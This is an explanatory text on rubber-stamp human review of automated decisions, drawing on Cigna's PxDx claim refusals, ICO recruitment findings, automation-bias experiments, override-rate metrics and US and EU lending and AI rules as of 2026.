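In March 2023, two US news organisations, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported how Cigna produced such letters. Its system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), relied on a list that people had written. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna hired in 2010 to find savings, worked with a team to list the tests and procedures Cigna would pay for with each illness. Software compared the procedure and diagnosis on each claim with the list. If the pair wasn't there, the software sent the claim to a medical director for refusal. Former employees said that the medical directors signed these refusals electronically, in batches, without opening a patient's file, and one said that signing 50 took only 10 seconds.

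According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

For cheap tests, PxDx mostly replaced automatic payment rather than careful review. Under the older procedure, a nurse and a medical director both looked at a claim before Cigna refused it. Their review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna paid many small bills without one. In 2014 it was paying every claim for one nerve test without looking at the file. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Cigna added the test, though it had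 predicted "a negative customer experience" in a company presentation.

Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna therefore needed doctors to sign its refusals, even if they found nothing. Muney called having doctors review each refusal an "administrative hassle" and said Cigna would have to hire many more. Spending two minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours in those two months, the work of about 29 full-time doctors. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, that is $5 a claim. A full review of the old kind might well have cost more than it saved, but a short look at the patient's notes probably wouldn't have. As with the lender's referral band, the people who designed the process decided how much attention each refusal would get.

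Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to check for one. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would have stood without further review.

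### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna told the reporters that their account was "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to pay for routine screenings faster by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes. It also pointed out that it reviewed these claims after treatment, so a refusal never stopped anyone from getting care. But a refusal could still leave the patient with the bill.

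Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Cigna replied more fully in the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), saying that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a refusal only if they agreed with it. Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors would overturn a refusal on appeal if the patient showed that the test was necessary. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx was an "algorithm".

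Even if Cigna is right about the time, the doctor in its account reviews only the procedure, the diagnosis and the policy, which the software has already compared. That doctor can catch a mistake in the matching, but can't learn that a patient has aching bones and that the patient's own doctor had a good reason to order the test. That information was in the medical record, which the independent reviewer read.

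The patients' insurance plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it met this requirement because doctors were the ones using the PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna couldn't reasonably read the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

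The ruling made no finding about what the doctors did, because at that stage the court had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. The court also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The remaining claims could lead to an order that Cigna change how it handles insurance claims. A patient may therefore be able to show that nobody properly reviewed an insurance claim without showing that the insurer owed any money. Three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, couldn't challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it hadn't used PxDx on their insurance claims.

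By August 2026 two patients remained in the case, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed giving the patients until 29 October to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of others, and Cigna until January 2027 to respond. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. Until a court hears the evidence, the best account of what Cigna's doctors did comes from former employees and leaked records, and Cigna disputes it.

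### Quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls this arrangement **quasi-automation**, in which a person rubber-stamps the decisions of an otherwise fully automated process. Wagner worried that companies could add such a person to escape the rules on automated decisions. European regulators try to prevent this by treating a decision with only token review as solely automated.

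One of Wagner's examples is a system that searches airline passenger records for possible criminals. It estimates a probability for each passenger, and police officers choose how high that probability must be before they search someone. Officers are very unlikely to ignore a flag, partly because the police use the searches to test the system. They have some power over the cut-off but almost none over individual cases. Their position is like that of a credit committee that sets the cut-off for loans and then has to tell applicants they have been refused.

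Wagner offers seven signs for telling quasi-automation from a decision that a person really makes. The person should have enough time, suitable qualifications, all the relevant information and proper support. Wagner also asks whether the system serves the person or the person has to adapt to the system. The sixth sign is personal liability. If an employee carries a lot of legal risk but has little control, the company may be keeping them there to take the blame, as a "moral crumple zone". The last sign is whether the person has the authority to change decisions and regularly does so.

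PxDx illustrates why qualified reviewers aren't enough. Cigna's medical directors were doctors, far better qualified than the low-paid content moderators in another of Wagner's examples. But according to the former employees, they had neither the time nor the information to use their training. Qualifications also make a rubber stamp more convincing, because a patient who gets a letter signed by a doctor may reasonably assume that a doctor thought about the case.

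### Managers who mostly read the best applications

A company can end up with quasi-automation without intending to. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, talked to more than 30 employers about software that scores job applicants. Its report *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions, though most believed that their managers decided and the software only helped.

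The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a typical case. Software rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can open everyone's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The manager therefore decides which candidates succeed, but merely confirms the software's decision to reject the others.

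Managers have an understandable reason to work this way. In another of the ICO's examples, from its *Key findings*, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. Reading the 9,900 unsuccessful ones for five minutes each would take 825 hours. The company will also notice if it hires someone unsuitable, but will probably never find out that it rejected someone good. Similarly, lenders will probably never find out which of the applicants they refused would have repaid. Unless a company deliberately prevents it, reviewers will tend to concentrate on cases where the company could lose money and neglect the people who most need a second look.

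Some employers also rejected applicants based on their answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had a required qualification. The ICO extends its payment-card exception to these questions, so an applicant who accidentally ticks the wrong box may have no right to a human review.

Companies' own reports are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey of businesses that use AI, in which 84% said they check its output, 67% said they check it significantly, and 2% reported no oversight. In a Bank of England survey, 55% of the AI applications at UK financial firms involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

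These figures don't necessarily conflict with what the ICO found. An employer whose managers carefully read every green application can truthfully say that it checks the software's output significantly, and a survey about whole systems won't show how the red ones are handled. The ICO's evidence is also limited, because the employers volunteered, it wasn't an audit, and the regulator looked at procedures, not at what happened to the candidates. But employers who volunteer are probably more careful than average, so the problem may be worse elsewhere.

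### Whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation

Researchers often blame weak review on **automation bias**, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The largest recent experiment on hiring and lending suggests that this bias isn't the whole problem, and that a company can't fix weak review just by training reviewers to be more sceptical.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) is a study from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They then held interviews and workshops to find out why people had decided as they did.

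In a study by the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), professionals were just as likely to follow the biased system's advice as the fair system's. If human oversight worked as a check on discrimination, they should have rejected the biased advice more often. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions, but it didn't remove the effect of the participants' own biases.

According to an earlier account from EU Policy Lab (2024), the participants largely ignored the AI's advice. People who ignore a recommendation may fall back on their own prejudices. Reviewers can therefore fail by trusting either the machine or themselves too much, and training that corrects one problem could make the other worse.

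A reviewer also sees one file at a time, which makes discrimination hard to notice. Suppose a model gives women scores that are 0.03 too low. A woman who scores 0.73 on a loan that needs 0.75 looks like any other narrow refusal, and her file doesn't show that a man with the same finances would have scored 0.76. Someone who compares the scores of thousands of men and women can find the pattern. The experiment is consistent with this, since the people who designed the fair system's recommendations reduced gender bias when the reviewers didn't.

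The result fits older research by Ben Green and Yiling Chen. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), they asked people online to predict whether borrowers would repay and whether criminal defendants would cause trouble if released before trial. Participants couldn't reliably judge the accuracy of the model's predictions or their own, and they didn't rely on the model more when it was performing well. These participants were members of the public, but Gaudeul and colleagues' test of professionals seems to weaken the hope that professionals would do better.

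### Reviewers with only one button

A reviewer's job also affects whether they feel responsible for the result. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me*, 274 people watched ten videos of a delivery drone that ran into problems such as bad weather. They had up to seven seconds to choose an action. Software greyed out any of the six actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one. The software was always right about what was unsafe until a final round, in which the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

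People who were offered only one action felt less responsible for the crash than those offered two, four or six. The number made no difference among those offered more than one, so a choice between two actions seems to have been enough to make people feel more responsible. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone.

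When people felt less responsible, they did not hold the software's developer more responsible. If employees at a lender react the same way, a reviewer who can only confirm refusals may feel that the decision isn't theirs, without giving more thought to who made it. That reviewer would have little reason to report that the cut-off looks wrong. A "reject the recommendation" button might not help much if it only returns the file to a queue, since that resembles the option to do nothing.

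The study is only loosely comparable to consumer lending. The participants flew no real drones, most had little relevant experience, and the researchers measured how responsible people felt rather than how responsible they were. The results also show why companies might like to restrict people's choices. People with one option made better decisions than the rest because the software had already picked the right answer. But they contributed almost nothing, so a company could get the same result without them.

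### When a person adds something

Reviewers can also do harm by overruling a machine that was right. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies that combined people with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses came in decision tasks. Adding a person made results worse when the AI outperformed people, but when it didn't, the combination did better than either alone.

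The comparison is demanding because the team must beat its best member. A lender might still improve its loan officers' decisions by giving them a model, even if the model alone would do better. But as models improve, a general-purpose human check becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone.

Evidence from lending gives some support to both sides. In *Rise of the Machines*, Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams report an experiment in which a car-loan company randomly assigned applications to human underwriters or to software. The software's loans earned about 10% more profit and had a default rate about 7% lower. Part of the extra profit came from higher interest rates, so some of the lender's gain came at borrowers' expense. The experiment compared people with software across ordinary applications and didn't test reviewers who look only at borderline files or files with missing data,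 where a person has the best chance of helping.

Other evidence shows that loan officers can know things a score leaves out. In *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes*, Fisman, Paravisini and Vig (2017) studied a large bank in India whose officers moved between branches. When an officer shared a borrower's religion or caste, the borrower got more credit and was also more likely to repay. Favouritism alone should have made repayment worse, so the officers seem to have been better at judging people from their own community, or at getting them to repay.

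This discretion is useful, but it is an awkward argument for human review because borrowers from other communities benefited less from it, and a model that used religion or caste to the same effect would be unlawful in many places. To get the information without the unfairness, a lender could have its reviewers ask every applicant the same questions, such as whether last year's drop in income was temporary.

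A reviewer may also work harder if someone can check the work. In *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (2013), Paravisini and Schoar studied a bank in Colombia whose credit committees judged small-business loans partly on information that wasn't in any model. The bank gave randomly chosen committees a credit score for each applicant. The scores made the committees more productive and lending more profitable. Committee members put in more effort even when they only expected to see a score later. One explanation is that people use what they know more carefully when somebody could compare their judgment with a number.

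The evidence on whether human reviewers help is mixed. They are most likely to help when they have information the model lacks, and when someone notices whether they used it. PxDx, as its former doctors describe it, met neither condition.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies. Green argues that they depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, which nobody has properly tested. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green writes that the policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency can buy a doubtful system, promise that an official will check its results, and later blame the official for what goes wrong.

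Green argues that a useless reviewer is worse than having no reviewer, because without the promise of review the agency might not have dared to use the system, or a regulator might have stopped it. Wilson and colleagues describe a related habit they call "humanwashing", after greenwashing, in which companies mention a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does.

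PxDx fits the argument fairly well, although Cigna is a private company. State laws required a doctor's review, Cigna supplied a doctor's signature, and it began refusing claims it used to pay. If the law had banned automated refusals, or openly allowed them provided patients got a quick appeal, everyone would at least have known what was happening. But the example also shows why people want laws that require a doctor's review. A doctor who had read van Terheyden's record would probably have approved the test, as the independent reviewer did.

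One reply to Green's objection is that it applies to bad review, and that companies know how to provide better. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, adopt four conditions that other researchers had proposed. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (they mustn't be exhausted, for instance), and the motivation to do the job well. People tend to forget motivation. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases, so a doctor who stopped to open files would have looked slow.

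Giving reviewers more time does not automatically solve the problem. Faas and colleagues asked small groups of experts in psychology and computer science to check how an AI had graded student tests. The groups had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they learned where the AI tended to go wrong and concentrated on borderline cases. A lender could apply this by giving reviewers 30 incomplete or borderline files a day instead of 300 assorted ones.

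Green's proposal allows for this. Agencies would have to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopted an algorithm, and the public would get a say. The disagreement is then a practical one about what counts as evidence, and the easiest number for companies to supply is an override rate.

### What an override rate can prove

An **override rate** is the share of a system's recommendations that reviewers change. Wagner suspects quasi-automation if a person very rarely disagrees with the machine. A low rate is a sensible warning sign, but the rate alone is little help in judging whether the disagreements were right.

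In the earlier example, a lender sends 1,000 applicants with a 12% risk of default to a reviewer, who overturns 664 of the software's refusals. A hypothetical second reviewer overturns the same number at random, without reading anything.

| | Reads the files | Overturns at random |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| Good payers approved | 616 | 584 |
| Defaulters approved | 48 | 80 |
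| Lender's result after review costs | €35,200 | −€60,800 |

A regulator who saw only the first row couldn't tell these two apart. The lender could see the difference in its defaults, but only after months or years of repayments.

A high rate of overturned decisions can be a bad sign. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied companies that gave job applicants a test and let managers overrule the result. Managers who overruled it more often tended to hire people who left sooner. A high rate can also reflect a target, since reviewers told to overturn 10% of refusals would do so whether or not 10% of the refusals were wrong.

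A change rate of zero is more informative, provided there are enough files. Suppose one refusal in 100 contains a mistake, and a careful reviewer notices seven in ten of them. That reviewer would still find nothing in 300 files about one time in eight, but practically never in 3,000. So if a reviewer has seen 3,000 refusals and changed none, either the reviewer isn't really looking, or can't change anything, or mistakes are much rarer than the company thought. The company should have to show it if the explanation is that mistakes are rarer.

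The override rate also depends on which decisions the company counts. Suppose a hiring manager reads 100 applications the software marked green and rejects 20 of them, then confirms the rejection of 900 red ones at a glance. The override rate is 20% for the green candidates, 2% overall and zero for the people the software turned down. All three figures are accurate, but a company under scrutiny will be tempted to publish the 20%.

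Success rates on appeal don't show how often refusals are wrong. If 5% of patients appeal and half of them win, the insurer has overturned 2.5% of its refusals, but we don't know how many of the other 95% were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the error rate is lower among those who don't. Or the people who give up may have less time, money or medical knowledge than van Terheyden.

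A better test is to put files with known mistakes in the reviewer's queue. A lender could make up 50 applications in which a missing credit limit has lowered the score. If the reviewer misses all 50, the lender can be about 95% confident that the reviewer catches fewer than 6% of such mistakes. The test should include some correct refusals, because a reviewer who overturns every refusal would catch all 50 mistakes.

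The lender can measure automation bias more directly by hiding the recommendation. If reviewers agree with the software on 98% of files when they can see its answer, but on only 80% of similar files when they can't, the recommendation is clearly changing their decisions. To learn whether it makes those decisions worse, the lender has to find out who was right about the other 18%. For loans, it can do that only by approving some of those applicants and waiting to see whether they repay.

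Neither test works as well for discrimination. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that EU non-discrimination law depends more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to say whether a reviewer who accepted a recommendation was swayed by the machine or just agreed with it. Planted files also test only for mistakes that someone has already thought of.

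Reviewers' notes may be more useful than the rate at which they overturn decisions. If a lender's reviewers overturn 60 refusals in a month and 40 of their notes mention a missing credit limit, the credit committee can change how the model treats an empty field, so that the next applicant with the same gap doesn't need a reviewer to notice it.

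## Duties and liability for the design of the rules

A credit committee may fix a bad rule voluntarily, but several laws also hold the company responsible for the rule itself. Under these laws, a regulator can act even if no refused applicant has complained, and without having to establish whether anyone read a particular file.

### The settlement with Earnest

In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about how it had designed its lending decisions, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The settlement agreement, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the allegations, which Earnest denied and no court ruled on.

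Earnest's process generally had three stages. In the first two, knock-out rules rejected some people. In the third, a model scored the rest and recommended whether to lend to them and at what interest rate.

Until 30 June 2023, one of Earnest's **knock-out rules** refused anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a green card holder (permanent resident). It refused them before they could submit a full application, so Earnest never considered whether they could repay. Federal rules let lenders consider immigration status when judging their chances of being repaid, but the state objected that refusing people automatically, without that judgment, risked discriminating by national origin.

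The state also objected to Earnest's use of **school default rates**. The US Department of Education publishes a "cohort default rate" for each college, the average rate at which its former students default on their loans. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans included a subscore based on this rate. Two graduates with the same income and payment record could get different scores because other former students of their colleges had defaulted at different rates. According to the state, this was more likely to hurt Black and Hispanic applicants than White applicants. Earnest's staff, not a learning algorithm, had chosen the variables and their weights.

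The third complaint was that Earnest used **untested models**, never checking whether they produced worse results for some groups. Its own policy required someone to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met the company's fair lending policy, but the officer never received a certificate. A regulator can prove a failure like this from the company's records, without working out who should have got a loan.

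Human judgment was also part of the problem. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model, although written policy reserved exceptions for a senior credit officer or committee. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no guidance on how to weigh them. An underwriter could offer better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm, whatever the applicant's score. In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases. Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions, so the model could repeat any arbitrariness in them.

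Under the settlement, Earnest can no longer use school default rates or school rankings in any model, and must drop the green card rule. It must test its models and knock-out rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep an inventory of its knock-out rules, with their thresholds, the periods it used them and their test results. It must also appoint a "steward" responsible for the rules. A separate team oversees the models, and employees can report concerns to it without repercussions. After an initial compliance report, Earnest must report to the state annually for three more years.

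Earnest must also keep data on each application, including whether the borrower later fell behind on the loan, if one was made. These records can show that one group gets fewer loans than another, but not how many refused applicants would have repaid. Earnest could therefore pass every test even if its cut-off were far too strict for everyone.

The $2.5 million went to the state, which may pass some of it on to consumers but doesn't have to. Refused applicants can still bring their own claims.

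### How a neutral rule can discriminate

A school's default rate says nothing about an applicant's race. Discrimination law can still reach it through **disparate impact**, the principle that a neutral rule may be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even if nobody intended that effect. The US Supreme Court accepted the principle for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), about a power company that required a high school diploma for jobs that people without one could do well. US courts usually take three steps:

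1. The person challenging the rule shows that this particular rule causes a substantially worse result for a protected group.
2. The company shows that the rule serves a legitimate business need.
3. The challenger can still win by showing that another rule would serve that need with less harm to the group.

Suppose 1,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants ask a US lender for a loan. The lender earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $2,700 on a default, the same numbers as in the earlier example but in dollars. It runs the applications through its model once with the school default rate and once without it. All the figures are invented.

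| | With school default rate | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 700 | 690 |
| Black applicants approved | 500 | 560 |
| Black approval rate as a share of the White rate | 71% | 81% |
| Defaults | 60 | 66 |
| Lender's profit | $180,000 | $177,000 |

With the school variable included, the Black approval rate is 71% of the White rate. US employment regulators have long treated a figure below 80% as a warning sign, and people who test lending models often borrow that threshold, although it doesn't decide a case. The approval rates alone wouldn't prove that the variable caused the gap, since the groups' incomes and debts may also differ. The second run helps because it changes only the school variable.

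At the second step, the lender can point to its $3,000 of extra profit. At the third, the challenger can reply that dropping the variable would give 60 more Black applicants a loan and cost the lender only 1.7% of its profit, or $50 for each of those applicants. Lawyers disagree about whether an alternative has to serve the lender equally well or can be slightly worse. If the alternative has to be equally profitable, this lender wins. The lender would also argue that ten White applicants would lose a loan they now get.

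An applicant can't run this comparison, because only the lender has the model and other applicants' files. It is difficult even for the lender, because federal rules generally stop it from asking about race outside mortgage lending, so testers often have to estimate race from surnames and addresses. A duty to test matters a great deal because, without one, a company that never tests has little evidence against it in its files.

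European law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage is unlawful unless the company can show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim.

None of this helps with a rule that is equally bad for everyone. If missing credit limits lower scores at the same rate in every group, the Sunday applicant has no discrimination claim. The 1,580 good payers the invented lender refuses have no such claim either, unless the refusals fall more heavily on a protected group.

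### US credit rules in 2026

The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, national origin and several other characteristics. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, removed the test and declared that the act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. The change took effect on 21 July.

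Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the CFPB adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* connects the change to an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had already dropped disparate impact from supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

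That kind of evidence will be rare in automated lending. A committee that adds school default rates to a model has an ordinary commercial reason to do so and never has to mention race. Choosing the variable as a stand-in for race would still be intentional discrimination, but someone would have to prove that the committee did so.

A court may overturn the CFPB's reading. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed with three other organisations on 27 May, asks a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule on the grounds that the CFPB exceeded its powers. But the act protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A victory would therefore mostly help people who apply for credit afterwards.

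Disparate impact still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, a separate federal law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the change will matter most for credit cards, car finance and personal loans. State laws that recognise disparate impact also remain in force, and the article highlights New Jersey's.

The Fair Housing Act does not cover student loans like Earnest's. Massachusetts had argued that the school default variable violated the federal credit act and, separately, that it was unfair under the state's consumer protection law. The CFPB's change undermines only the first argument. Earnest also agreed to keep testing, so it must do so whatever the CFPB decides.

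Two people refused by the same car finance company under the same rule may now have different rights if they live in different states. A national lender might still test its rules in every state, because running separate models for each would be inconvenient.

### Specific reasons for a refusal

The 2026 changes kept US lenders' duty to explain credit refusals, which also affects rule design. A lender that refuses credit must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must either give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or software made the decision, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a token reviewer.

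In the US, the Sunday lender would have to name what lowered the applicant's score, perhaps "balances too high compared with credit limits". Writing only that the applicant scored 0.70 and needed 0.75 wouldn't be enough. An applicant who barely uses their cards would see at once from the stated reason that something was wrong, but they couldn't tell how much the mistake mattered or what score a corrected file would get.

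The accuracy of a notice depends partly on decisions people made long before anyone applied. When Earnest's employees refused someone manually, they picked one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Massachusetts alleged that versions of the menu left out some or all of the educational factors, although the models used school default rates, school rankings and degree types. If the real reason wasn't on the menu, the employee chose another one. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the application, without being able to see how it had reached that decision.

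Someone marked down because of their college could therefore have received a notice giving a different reason, and spent a year fixing the wrong problem. Earnest must now have methods for using models that people can interpret, and for checking that each reason on each notice is accurate. This affects its choice of model as well as its notices, because a lender can't lawfully rely on a model to refuse people if it can't find out why the model refuses them.

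### The EU AI Act's duties for credit and insurance

The EU's AI Act classifies two kinds of consumer decision system as high-risk: those that assess people's creditworthiness, unless they are used to detect fraud, and those that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Car and home insurance aren't on the list. The table shows the main duties for high-risk systems, using the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A "provider" is the company that develops the system or has it developed, so a bank that builds and uses its own model is both provider and deployer.

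| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, override it and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to trained people with authority and support, check that the input data it controls are relevant, monitor the system, and tell people that it is being used on them | 2 December 2027 |
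| 27 | Deployer | Before first use, assess who could be harmed and how, and plan oversight and a way to complain | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to someone it seriously affects | 2 August 2026, but see below |

Article 14 requires a design that makes human oversight possible, but it doesn't require a person to approve each refusal. Article 26 requires the deployer to put suitable people in charge of that oversight. Reviewers often lack the time or information to find mistakes, so the impact assessment in Article 27 may be more useful. A lender that does it honestly will have to consider what happens to people with incomplete files and what it will do for them. The lender must send the results to a regulator, but the Act sets no limit on the number of wrongful refusals.

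The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined entirely by people, which leaves a surprising gap. Software that does nothing but refuse everyone with a recent bankruptcy probably isn't AI in this sense. A lender could therefore have all these duties for its scoring model and none for a knock-out rule that rejects people a moment earlier. Massachusetts made Earnest test both, which seems more sensible because the applicant gets the same refusal either way.

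The duties in Articles 14, 26 and 27 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them by 16 months because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation didn't postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so formally that article already applies. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation did postpone the provisions that define them. An applicant who relied on Article 86 today would probably face a dispute over whether it has any effect yet. Data protection law and the new consumer credit directive are safer grounds for demanding an explanation.

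Systems already on the market by December 2027 are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes how the amendment clarifies this exemption. According to the regulation's preamble, one lawfully supplied unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A lender could therefore adopt a model in November 2027 and use it for years without these duties, although most lenders will eventually redevelop their models and lose the exemption. Raising a cut-off from 0.60 to 0.75 might not count as a design change, even though it could affect far more applicants than a technical update.

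The same regulation makes testing for discrimination easier. Deployers may now use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias if doing so is strictly necessary and they protect the data properly. This removes one of the better excuses for not testing, but the permission doesn't oblige anyone to test.

### Colorado's change of direction

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have regulated the design of automated decisions directly, by requiring developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care and to assess the systems' impact every year. The state replaced the act before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the new law drops both requirements. Governor Jared Polis signed that law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made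 from 1 January 2027.

The new law focuses on individual refusals. It covers decisions about lending, insurance, jobs, housing and several other areas when a system's output "materially influences" them. This can include decisions made by a human who relied on a score. Companies must tell people beforehand that they use such a system. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, they must explain in plain language what part the system played. The person affected can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision.

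The law requires the person doing that review to have training, authority to change the decision and enough information to understand the system's output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". A doctor who signed 50 insurance refusals in ten seconds would not meet these requirements.

But a company has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The invented lender makes money by reviewing borderline applicants, so it could hardly call those reviews unreasonable. It loses money by reviewing the riskiest applicants, and might argue that they aren't entitled to a review. The law also requires companies to correct only the facts behind scores and predictions, not the scores and predictions themselves. Lenders whose federal refusal notices already contain everything Colorado requires don't have to send a second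 notice.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. According to its original summary (Colorado General Assembly, *SB26-189*, 2026), the bill created no new right for individuals to sue but set out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers in lawsuits under existing discrimination law. Another provision cancels contract terms that would make one company pay for another's own discriminatory use of a system (Holland & Knight, 2026). A lender therefore can't buy a model on the condition that the vendor covers the cost if the lender uses it to discriminate. This is one of the few rules in the law that directly affect how carefully a company chooses and uses its criteria.

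The start date is still uncertain. The Colorado Attorney General took comments on draft rules until a hearing on 26 October and must adopt final rules by 1 January. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least another 12 months. The attorney general's office had kept the January date but promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber found that promise too vague to plan around.

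Elon Musk's company xAI has also challenged the 2024 act in court. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the case could delay the new law, and Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is suspended. The draft rules kept the January date, so companies would be unwise to count on a delay.

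Colorado has in effect replaced yearly company assessments of the rule with reviews of outcomes on request. Applicants who know that something is wrong may do better under the new law because they can demand a review. The change is worse for people who don't ask, since companies no longer have to look for them.

### Losses that design duties don't cover

Most of these duties lead to fines, orders or better procedures, but the Sunday applicant wants the lost deposit back. European law offers less help with that than one might expect.

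The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Under its preamble, neither discrimination nor pure economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't result from an injury or damaged property, creates liability by itself. A deposit lost because a lender refused a loan is pure economic loss, so the directive doesn't cover it.

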